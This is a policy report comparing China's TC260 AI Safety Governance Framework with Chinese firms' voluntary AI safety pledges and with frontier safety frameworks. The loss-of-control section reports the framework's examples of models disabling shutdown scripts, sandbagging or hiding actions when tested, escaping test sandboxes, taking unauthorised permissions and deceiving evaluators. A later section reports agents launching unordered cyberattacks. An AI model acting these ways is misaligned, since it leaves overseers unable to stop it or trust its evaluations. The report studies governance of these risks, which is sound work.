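# China's TC260 AI Safety Governance Framework and Chinese companies' voluntary AI safety commitments

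## Who wrote and who signed the Chinese AI safety documents

The AI Safety Governance Framework is a non-binding Chinese document that classifies AI risks and recommends measures against them. A standards committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), published version 1.0 in September 2024, version 2.0 a year later and version 3.0 in September 2026. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the voluntary AI Safety Commitments (the 2024 pledges) in December 2024. A revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 pledges), came out in July 2025.

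The framework and the pledges come from different parts of the Chinese government, although they deal with overlapping risks and first appeared within four months of each other. The public record of who took part in each is incomplete.

### Four kinds of document

A technical standard sets requirements or test methods in enough detail that someone can check a product or procedure against them. Committees such as TC260 draft standards with companies and research institutes. Some Chinese standards are mandatory, while others are recommendations that still matter when a regulator relies on them. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21* reports on the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security and notes that they deal more with current harms than with emerging risks from the most advanced models.

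The TC260 framework is non-binding guidance in which a state-linked body tells regulators, developers and users which risks it sees and what it thinks they should do. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, compare it to the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some grounds for this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 circulated a draft plan of the standards needed to put it into practice, and ten days after version 2.0 it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standardisation, gives the planned standard's title as "Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Application" in its notice *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

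In an industry pledge, an association or similar body drafts a common text and companies sign it. The pledge binds only the companies that sign, and only by their promise. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) already recommended guiding industry associations in cybersecurity and AI towards "self-regulation conventions that exceed regulatory requirements", but did not name any associations.

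Finally, a company can write a safety policy for itself. This report calls a developer's published policy a frontier safety framework if it states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, at what threshold it acts, and what it then does. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Such a policy covers only the company that wrote it, and that company can rewrite it. The word "framework" is confusing here because it also appears in the name of TC260's guidance and the name of the 2025 pledges.

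### Anquan: one word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". English-language writing on AI often uses "safety" for harm that comes from a system's own errors or behaviour and "security" for protection against attackers. Translators of Chinese titles have chosen between the two differently from one document to the next. The official English for *anquan* is "cybersecurity" in TC260's own name but "safety" in the title of its framework. Journalists vary too. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, writes about the "AI Safety Governance Framework", but the article links to a story about a "security governance framework".

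The English wording of the pledges changed between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 text has "Safety" in its title and promises "safety teams". The bilingual text in CnAISDA's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) has "Security and Safety" in its title and promises "security and safety teams". The 2025 Chinese title uses the word *anquan* only once.

The framework and the pledges both have *rengong zhineng anquan*, "AI *anquan*", in their Chinese titles, so the difference between their English titles doesn't show that the companies added security to their concerns in 2025, or that they care about it more than TC260 does. *Anquan* covers both safety and security, which also affects what the companies have promised. A firm that gave AI to its existing data-security staff could fairly say that it had set up an *anquan* team, even if nobody on it studied the behaviour of models.

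### The institutions behind the documents

The TC260 framework belongs to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. TC260 is formally a committee of the national standards administration, which is why "of SAC" follows its name on the title pages, but in practice the CAC guides the work. Sheehan and Singer count both TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT/CC, among the organisations under the CAC. All three versions came out during the annual Cybersecurity Week, a CAC event. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the newsletter Geopolitechs interprets the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI policy while it is in no hurry to issue new binding rules.

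The pledges come from organizations linked to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the ministry, runs the secretariat of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which launched the 2024 pledges. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes the AIIA as an industry body that works closely with CAICT, while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls it a part of CAICT. The difference matters less because Yu Xiaohui is both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the AIIA.

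Each side also has its own programme of research and standards. TC260's draft plan of January 2025 mapped 24 current and future standards. A month earlier, MIIT had set up a separate AI standardisation committee with a working group on safety and governance. That committee published its own draft plan in March 2025, with most of the work due in two to three years. According to Concordia AI, the MIIT committee concentrates on industry standards, which rank below national ones. CAICT was publishing on the subject before TC260's framework existed. The preface to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, presents the report as a continuation of CAICT's earlier publications, including a 2022 "AI *anquan* framework".

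None of this rules out cooperation. Chinese ministries often send experts to each other's drafting groups, and a company can both help TC260 and sign an AIIA pledge. Comparing the names of contributors and signatories would help establish whether that happened here.

### Who drafted each version of the framework

Version 1.0 lists only TC260 as its author. TC260 released it on 9 September 2024. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 led the work and gathered input from across the AI community, and the CAC orchestrated the release. It is unverified which institutions supplied the input and whether CNCERT/CC was already among them.

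The drafters of version 2.0 are easier to identify. According to the CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, CNCERT/CC organised AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write the text under the CAC's guidance. MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025) also reports that CNCERT/CC led the work. Jiang's *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (2025) reports that version 2.0 was released in Kunming on 15 September 2025. Some accounts credit version 2.0 to TC260 and others to CNCERT/CC, and both are right in a sense. CNCERT/CC organised the drafting, and the CAC describes the text as a "technical document" of TC260, so the committee issued it.

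The lead changed again for version 3.0, which TC260 released on 14 September 2026 at the opening ceremony of that year's Cybersecurity Week. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) mentions only "professional institutions", research institutes and companies. The CAC's notice, republished by the state news agency Xinhua as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names two of the institutions: the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a research body linked to the CAC, and the CAC's data and technology support centre. The notice does not mention CNCERT/CC, which may be among the unnamed institutions. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) places the ceremony in Jinan, and its editor's note attributes the framework to "the Chinese government". This overstates the framework's authority, since the issuing body is a standards committee and the text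 creates no legal duties.

Staff of both drafting bodies explained the new version to state media that week. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the new version's priorities, quotes Wang Zhiwei of the data and technology centre on gaps in compliance testing, and Li Yangchun of the Academy on combining companies' self-assessment with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The report presents industry self-regulation as one element of governance, alongside government supervision and companies' own responsibility. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, who speaks for industry bodies in the report, suggests that they collect case studies, pass on news of incidents, and bring users and security vendors together to write standards. The report does not mention the AIIA or its pledges. One news report is thin evidence, but it suggests that the framework's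 promoters think first of the cybersecurity industry when they talk about self-regulation.

### Whom the acknowledgements thank

The English text of version 1.0 of the framework has no acknowledgements page, which would be the simplest proof that a pledge signatory or an MIIT body contributed to it. Its table of contents runs from governance principles to guidelines for general users, followed only by a table matching risks to countermeasures.

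Sheehan and Singer report that Version 2.0 has acknowledgements, which include leading research laboratories, universities, the most influential "government-adjacent technical organizations", and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. Both companies had signed the 2024 pledges nine months earlier. CAICT fits the description of a government-adjacent technical organisation very well, but Sheehan and Singer do not name it, any other MIIT body or any of the remaining 15 signatories, so their presence in the acknowledgements is unverified.

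Version 3.0 has acknowledgements in Chinese on page 48 and in English on page 130, but who is named in them is also unverified. Two companies are therefore confirmed as both contributors to the framework and signatories of the pledge, and only for one version of the framework. The true number may well be higher, since China has few large AI developers.

### The 17 signatories of December 2024

Concordia AI reports that the signatories endorsed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) on 24 December 2024. The English version in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, ends with the signatories' legal names. The names are machine-translated, and some are hard to recognise.

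| Familiar name | Name in the translated list |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba (China) |
| Baidu | Beijing Baidu Network Technology |
| ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine) | Beijing Volcano Engine Technology |
| Megvii | Beijing Megvii Technology |
| 01.AI | Beijing Zero One Everything Technology |
| DeepSeek | Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research |
| Zhipu AI | Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology |
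| 4Paradigm | Fourth Paradigm (Beijing) Technology |
| Huawei | Huawei Technologies |
| iFlytek | iFlytek |
| Ant Group | Ant Technology Group |
| 360 | 360 Security Technology |
| SenseTime | Shanghai SenseTime Intelligent Technology |
| MiniMax | Shanghai Xiyu Technology |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems |
| China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) | China Telecom Artificial Intelligence Technology |
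| China Mobile | China Mobile Communications Group |

The list includes most of China's leading developers of large language models, along with older computer-vision and speech companies, a security firm and two state-owned telecoms operators. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is not on it. The AIIA evidently expected others to follow, since the heading refers to the "first companies to sign". A ByteDance subsidiary signed, and nothing in the text extends the promise to the parent company.

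Concordia AI points out that the pledges lack binding enforcement measures. But CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying them out, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It planned to compile the answers into a set of best practices. It also used the pledges to nudge companies towards safety frameworks of their own, encouraging them to share their methods for evaluating risk and citing the OpenAI and Anthropic policies.

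### Who announced the 2025 pledges, and who signed them

The 2025 pledges appeared under a new name, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that presented itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Concordia AI lists eight founding members: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development, another government-affiliated think tank.

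Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, regard the founding of CnAISDA as a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China. AI Frontiers reported later in 2025 that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, and that it served mainly as a voice in international discussions. Geopolitechs expects a newer body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to take over even that role. Version 3.0 of the TC260 framework is at least partly consistent with this forecast, since its principle on international cooperation names the new organisation as a platform to use.

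Yu Xiaohui of CAICT led the announcement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, together with representatives of Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Lab and other institutions. CAICT's notice describes the text as the AIIA's 2024 pledges with additions on international cooperation and on preventing risks from frontier AI. The same organisation therefore did the work on both versions, although the name on the cover changed.

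Accounts conflict over who signed the new version. An AI Frontiers article reports that some key companies, "notably including DeepSeek", were absent from the second round. According to another account, five new companies signed. A published reply to the AI Frontiers article argues that there was no second round. It describes the 2025 text as the AIIA's plan for further work, which companies had not yet signed because it set out future tasks. The reply adds that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed, in July 2025, how they had carried out their December 2024 pledges.

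The announcement says CAICT will work with "signatory companies" to put the text into practice through disclosure and testing, but it names none of them, and the phrase could simply mean the 17 companies that signed in 2024. In the opening paragraph, the members of CnAISDA launch the commitments and adopt them as "our code of conduct". None of the eight founding members is a commercial company, which is odd for a text about what developers will do before they release a model. This supports the reply on the main point. If there was no signing in July, DeepSeek's absence has no significance.

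"Work plan" is still a poor description, because the text consists of seven commitments in the same form as the six of 2024, and most repeat the earlier wording almost exactly. Companies may also have signed later, which would explain the count of five. DeepSeek certainly signed in December 2024, but without a list of names for the 2025 text, its position on that text is unknown.

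## Where the risk language matches and where it differs

The TC260 framework and the 2024 pledges cover many of the same subjects, but the actions they call for overlap much less. The framework is long and detailed, while the pledges fit on one page and describe how a company will organise its safety work.

### How the framework sorts risks

TC260's framework has sorted risks into three classes since version 2.0. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology itself, such as hallucinations (false outputs that a model presents as fact), poisoned training data or a backdoor in a software library. Application risks arise when people misuse the technology or when it fails in use, as when a criminal uses a model to write malicious code or a robot misreads its surroundings and injures someone. Secondary risks, which some translations call "derivative", are effects on society as a whole, such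 as lost jobs and rising demand for electricity.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) has only two classes of risk, inherent and application. Inherent risks come from models and algorithms, from data and from AI systems. Application risks are cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical, where "cognitive" covers propaganda and feeds that narrow what people see. Version 1.0 has no derivative class, although Geopolitechs says it does. SESEC says version 2.0 added that class. The mistake is understandable, because version 1.0 already mentioned changing views of employment and threats to the "traditional social order" under ethical risks.

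A risk's place in the catalogue is a poor guide to its political weight. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, but they point out that control over politically sensitive content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and they don't expect that to change.

### How the framework grades risks

In version 1.0, TC260 recommended grading AI systems by their features, functions and uses. It also proposed registering systems whose computing and reasoning capacities had reached "a certain threshold", but gave no number. Version 2.0 introduced a grading of risks based on what people use the system for, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The same model therefore poses a greater risk when a hospital relies on it for diagnosis than when a hobbyist uses it to write poems.

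Sheehan and Singer find the system high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. A draft standard on AI applications goes further. According to China Briefing, an assessor would combine the probability of a risk with the severity of its effects, and the highest applicable level would decide the overall grade. An application with one major risk and several low ones would presumably be graded major.

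Version 3.0 keeps the three factors in its principles and has an appendix on grading. CNR reports that the new version puts more stress on matching measures to the level of risk.

### What each version added

Version 1.0 already covered weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes human control, as well as bias, data leaks and foreign export restrictions. But Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China found that the framework's recommended technical measures largely lacked provisions aimed at the most serious of these risks.

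Jiang reports that TC260 attributed version 2.0 to progress "beyond expectation" in reasoning models and in small, capable open-source models. The new text covers criminals' use of open-source models, a "marked decline in demand for traditional labor", emotional dependence on chatbots, and the land, water and electricity that data centres consume. TC260 also reorganised its safety guidelines. Version 1.0 addressed developers, service providers and users in turn, while version 2.0 follows a system through development, deployment, operation and use.

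The main additions in TC260's version 3.0 concern AI that takes actions. One new group of risks covers agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools. These risks are excessive or stolen permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory. Another group covers embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines, and its risks range from sensors fed false data to failures that spread through a whole fleet. A third new group covers AI's effect on cybersecurity.

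In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 also warns about self-improvement. It says AI already shows signs of a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human foresight and control.

### The six pledges beside the framework

Signatories to the China AI Industry Alliance's text make six promises. The table pairs each one with the closest material in the framework. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

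| 2024 pledge | Nearest part of the TC260 framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Safety team, named leader, risk baselines, risk management over the life cycle | Duties of developers and providers (1.0); risk levels and life-cycle guidelines (2.0) | Each company sets its own baselines; the framework has a common scale |
| Testing and red-teaming before a release or update | Testing system based on risk levels (1.0) | The pledge fixes the moment of testing but not the depth |
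| Data security: detecting poisoning, encryption, access control | Data poisoning, leaks, unlawful collection, poor labelling (1.0 and 3.0) | The framework also covers consent |
| Infrastructure security: monitoring, penetration tests, incident response | Computing facilities, software components, supply chain (1.0 and 3.0) | The framework adds foreign export restrictions |
| Transparency about safety measures, capabilities, limitations and risks | Disclosure of principles, capacities, uses and risks (1.0) | The framework adds labels on AI output |
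| Frontier research, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI | AI becoming uncontrollable (1.0); agents and embodied AI (3.0) | The pledge is to study and publish; the framework names specific dangers |

The framework and the companies' commitments match most closely on data, infrastructure and transparency. These are long-standing cybersecurity concerns, and a company with a competent security department would already be doing much of what the commitments require.

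The baselines match less closely than they appear to. The English text calls for "realistic" baselines, while the Chinese wording in CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) means baselines that "fit actual needs". The 2025 English version of this clause is nearly the same as the 2024 version. Under either wording, the company decides what it needs, so two signatories could set very different baselines and both keep the pledge.

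The pledges omit some of the framework's largest subjects. Their 2024 text does not mention propaganda, politically harmful content or employment. In the 2025 Chinese text, the phrase rendered in English as "Prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models" is part of a sentence that bars models from unlawfully disclosing trade secrets, users' private information or uploaded files. At least in that version, the phrase is not a promise to control content, although the English could be read that way.

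The companies' pledge named agents and embodied AI in December 2024, when neither appeared in the TC260 framework's classification of risks. TC260 added separate risk groups for them almost two years later.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop it. TC260 listed it last among the ethical risks in version 1.0 of its framework and treated it as a future risk. It said AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans".

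Version 2.0 added a governing principle on loss of human control. According to Sheehan and Singer, a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first, with people keeping the final decision at critical stages. TC260 also suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. But the framework still described the danger in speculative terms. Jiang quotes a passage saying that sudden "leaps" in intelligence might lead AI to compete with humanity for control.

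Version 3.0 uses far more concrete language. TC260 now lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent flaws of models, alongside hallucination. TC260 says that, to complete a task, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

A text box gives examples. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user ordered them to shut down. Others recognised that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt AI and to trust safety evaluations. It attributes the cases to industry reports without naming the models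 or companies, so the box is evidence of what the committee takes seriously, not of new Chinese experiments. Version 3.0 also still lists the older fear of AI escaping human control as a secondary risk.

The corresponding language in the 2024 pledges is much less specific. The signatories promise to assess "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements" in frontier applications and to share their findings. The pledges don't mention deception, resistance to shutdown or tests for either. "Uncontrollable elements" could mean an agent that evades its operators or a robot arm with a faulty controller. The phrase shows that the companies were considering the general subject, but it doesn't commit them to looking for the behaviours that TC260 described in 2026, or to doing anything if they find them.

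### The sixth pledge in 2024 and 2025

The 2025 version of the sixth pledge no longer mentions uncontrollable elements, bias, discrimination, agents or embodied AI. These terms are missing from both the Chinese and English texts, so an error in the 2025 English translation can't explain the change. For 2024, the comparison relies on the English text alone.

CnAISDA's version replaces the old sentence with a promise to study the misuse of AI "in frontier fields" and to prevent it in "high-risk scenarios". The English text says "abuse" where the Chinese has *lanyong* (滥用), which covers improper use in general. The 2025 pledge is stronger in that it adds prevention, whereas the 2024 sentence covered only assessment.

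The announcement that accompanied the text mentions only additions and gives no reason for the deletion. An editor may simply have shortened the text, because the pledge's new heading includes a promise to prevent "safety and security risks in frontier fields", which is broad enough to cover loss of control. Still, a company that signed only the 2025 version would have made no explicit promise about loss of control. By contrast, TC260 made preventing it one of the framework's principles less than two months later.

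### Weapons and cyberattack

Version 1.0 of TC260's framework already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. TC260 proposed keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of training data and tracing the end use of AI systems to prevent weapons manufacture. These proposals are exceptions to Concordia AI's criticism of the technical measures, but both are brief, and neither involves testing whether a finished model can help someone build a weapon.

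Version 2.0 explains the danger in more detail. Jiang reports that TC260 recognises that broad training data may include basic weapons knowledge, and that some systems add retrieval tools, which look up outside documents while answering. Extremists could exploit the combination. The passage's heading refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons. This does not refer to AI escaping its operators, so a search for "loss of control" in the English text would return passages on both subjects. Sheehan and Singer cite the exclusion of sensitive training data as one of version 2.0's responses, but the measure dates from version 1.0. It is unverified whether version 3.0 keeps the passage on weapons.

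The 2024 pledges do not mention any type of weapon. Under the testing pledge, the China AI Industry Alliance prioritizes how large models perform in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could thoroughly test a medical chatbot for wrong diagnoses without checking whether it helps users make a pathogen.

The 2025 pledge on "high-risk scenarios" is closer to the framework's language. In the English text of version 1.0, TC260 uses almost the same phrase, "high-risk application scenarios", and gives the manufacture of weapons of mass destruction as its example. CnAISDA gives no examples, so a reader who knows the framework may well interpret the pledge in TC260's sense, while a signatory could equally decide that it means fraud or medical advice.

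The treatment of cyberattacks shows a similar gap. In version 1.0, TC260 was mainly worried about people using AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords or write malicious code. Version 3.0 adds attacks that nobody ordered. TC260 describes an agent with a legitimate task that forms the intention to attack by itself, crosses a security boundary and carries out the attack, which in serious cases could cause a large incident without warning. In another text box, TC260 notes that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks in research and tests. It also warns that defences built on fixed rules may fail against attackers who adapt quickly.

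The pledges contain a good deal about cybersecurity, including penetration tests and incident response plans, but these measures protect the company's own infrastructure from attackers. The 2024 text does not commit companies to finding out whether their models could attack someone else.

### Open-weight release

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese developers do this on a large scale, and official documents usually call it open source.

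On open-source, the companies pledged in 2024 only to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The Chinese text of 2025 is slightly more precise than the English version because it ties the measures to the act of release, with the phrase "when open-sourcing". Its word for "appropriate", *xiangying* (相应), suggests that the measures should correspond to something, presumably the risk. But the text doesn't specify any measures or say when a company should withhold a model.

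In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 barely addressed the risks of open-source models, though it warned that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products that others build on it. In version 2.0, it added that open-source models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of risks from open weights, but they are unimpressed by the proposed remedy of strengthening the assessment of how flaws spread.

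In version 3.0, TC260 describes the technical problem more precisely: users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and the developer cannot repair every copy after release. TC260 also criticises closed models in the same paragraph, because their developers design the safety rules alone and outsiders can hardly audit them, so it is not arguing that companies should stop publishing weights.

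Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed by China Daily, adds that version 3.0 calls for stronger safety management in the open-source ecosystem. In CNR's report, Wang Zhiwei points out, among other gaps in testing, that open-source components do not get regular specialist tests for backdoors. Wen and Wang at least indicate where work is needed, whereas the pledge lets each company decide what is appropriate.

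### Topics, stock phrases and procedures

The TC260 framework and the companies' commitments both cover poisoned data, insecure infrastructure, transparency, bias and, in some form, uncontrollable AI. This overlap is weak evidence of a connection, since anyone listing the problems of AI in 2024 would have named most of these.

The framework and the pledges also share phrases. Version 1.0 of the framework opens with a "people-centered approach" and "developing AI for good", and the introductions to both sets of pledges end with nearly the same words. In Chinese, *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本, "people-centred") appears in the 2025 pledges and in version 3.0 of the framework. The Chinese wording for "AI for good" differs slightly: CnAISDA uses *zhineng xiangshan* (智能向善), and TC260 uses *xiangshang xiangshan* (向上向善). The framework and the pledges also balance development against *anquan*, as Chinese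 policy texts on technology routinely do.

These expressions have a common source outside both documents. TC260 wrote version 1.0 to implement the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative, and Hong Yanqing, a law professor whom Jiang quotes, treats "AI for good" as an internationally agreed concept. Either organisation could therefore have used the phrases in 2024 without reading the other's text.

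Shared procedures would be better evidence, but there are few. Both texts call for testing, disclosure of what a model can do and where it may fail, and emergency preparations. But TC260's measures often need someone outside the company, such as a regulator that registers powerful systems or the third-party checkers whom Li Yangchun mentions in CNR's report. The companies accept the "oversight of all stakeholders" in general terms, but their pledges don't provide for inspections.

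The framework and the pledges also contain different measures for companies to take internally. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty life-cycle measures in version 2.0 of the framework, including a way to restore an earlier version of a model, checks on third-party tools and logs of a system's operation. None of those three is in the pledges. A company could also keep all six of the 2024 pledges without determining which of TC260's five risk levels applies to its product.

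## What a frontier safety framework requires and what Chinese developers have published

In a frontier safety framework, a developer sets a threshold in advance for each dangerous capability and ties its decisions to those thresholds. The framework must also provide for holding a model back if the safeguards for a threshold are not good enough.

This definition follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), which 16 companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

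### The parts of a framework

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also promised to explain how they chose the thresholds and to give examples of situations that would cross them. A company could base a threshold on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk or the setting in which people use it, as long as someone could check whether the model had crossed the threshold.

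The Seoul text does not name specific dangerous capabilities, so each company writes its own list. The most common entries are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve company policies published by December 2025.

| Part | What the Seoul signatories promised | How many of the twelve policies have it |
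|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | To identify severe risks | All twelve name some risks |
| Thresholds | To define intolerable risk and explain the choice | Nine have capability thresholds |
| Tests | To assess risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training | Nine say when they test; seven aim to draw out a model's full abilities |
| Safeguards | To explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | All twelve have safeguards for deployment; eleven protect model weights from theft |
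| Condition for stopping | Not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards can't keep risks below the thresholds | Nine have conditions for halting deployment; eight for halting development |

Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA are the three without capability thresholds, so their policies lack a defining part of a frontier safety framework.

These policies were voluntary at first, but lawmakers have started to rely on them. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that emerging legislation increasingly treats them as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

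The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A Chinese company that copied a Western framework in 2026 would therefore be making a weaker promise than its competitors made in Seoul.

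### The Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments

Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16 Seoul signatories. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. All three also signed the 2024 pledges. The other 14 companies that signed those pledges, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, were not among the 20 Seoul signatories.

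None of the three Chinese signatories was among the twelve companies with a published policy in December 2025. Five signatories from other countries were also absent from that group: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. AI Frontiers described compliance as patchy worldwide and reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments.

Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published a framework. A table in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists its framework as published, with implementation "in progress". A month later, the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported only that Zhipu had indicated it was developing a plan for existential risk. The 2026 index, which uses evidence up to 3 June, stated that Zhipu had no published framework and recommended that it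 publish one. The 2026 finding is more credible because it is later and agrees with the list of twelve. The earlier table may have relied on Zhipu's own answer to a survey, as it did for some other companies.

The institute reached the same conclusion about Alibaba and DeepSeek. It gave Zhipu and Alibaba a D- for their safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F. Mistral also received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It is unverified whether MiniMax or 01.AI has published a framework since December 2025. At the end of 2026, no Chinese company had a confirmed frontier safety framework.

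### A worked example: a model that can attack a network

Suppose a developer preparing to release a model discovers that it can break into a simulated company network without human help. The model finds a flaw in a server, steals a password and moves from one machine to the next.

Under version 3.0 of the TC260 framework, the developer would grade the risk by the model's intended use, level of intelligence and scale of use, and then choose measures to match. A tool for a few security firms could receive a lower grade than a model that anyone can download. TC260 attributes the danger of autonomous attacks partly to weak limits on a model's behaviour, poor isolation and inadequate real-time monitoring, so the developer would need to examine all three. TC260's grading principle does not set a level of attack capability at which the developer must withhold the model. The appendix on grading may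 set one, but this is unverified. TC260 also calls for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risks, which suggests that it does not consider the matter settled.

A company that signed the 2024 pledges might never discover that its model could attack others, because it promised to red-team the model but not to test for this ability. If it did find out, its safety team would compare the result with the company's own risk baseline. The company would also have to be open about the model's capabilities and risks, and take "appropriate" measures if it released the weights. It could still argue that it had kept every pledge if it published the finding and the model on the same day.

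Under a threshold-based framework, a developer decides how it will respond to a test result before running the test. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if it introduces an unprecedented kind of threat, which requires safeguards during development even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

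The company still judges its own model. OpenAI decides which level the network attack has reached and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The Future of Life Institute has urged it to bar its leaders from overruling its internal safety advisers. A threshold lets outsiders compare the decision with a rule that the company wrote earlier. It would also make an open-weight release hard to justify if users could remove the safeguards.

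### Company measures in 2026

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu announced in August 2026 that it would delay releasing the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, and would meanwhile give access only to selected security partners in controlled environments.

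Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of whether models can find known vulnerabilities, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the models Zhipu tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, only those two scored higher than GLM-5.3.

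Zhipu's announcement described a dangerous capability, test results, safeguards and limited access, which are most of the parts of a frontier safety framework. It lacked a threshold published in advance. Zhipu also fixed the length of the delay at the outset, whereas a company with a threshold would hold the model back until its safeguards were adequate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Zhipu acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people changed or used the model.

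Even so, the company did more than the 2024 pledges required. It assessed a capability that they don't mention and delayed a release because of it.

In October 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Moonshot had curbed cyber offence in its Kimi models and that ByteDance had a new safety department. It is unverified which requests Kimi now refuses, how large ByteDance's department is, or whether the department can stop a release. Moonshot was not among the 17 companies that signed the pledges in 2024, so they can't explain its decision. ByteDance's cloud subsidiary did promise to set up a safety team, but the new department appeared nearly two years later, and other pressures could have led to it.

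### How CAICT followed up the pledges

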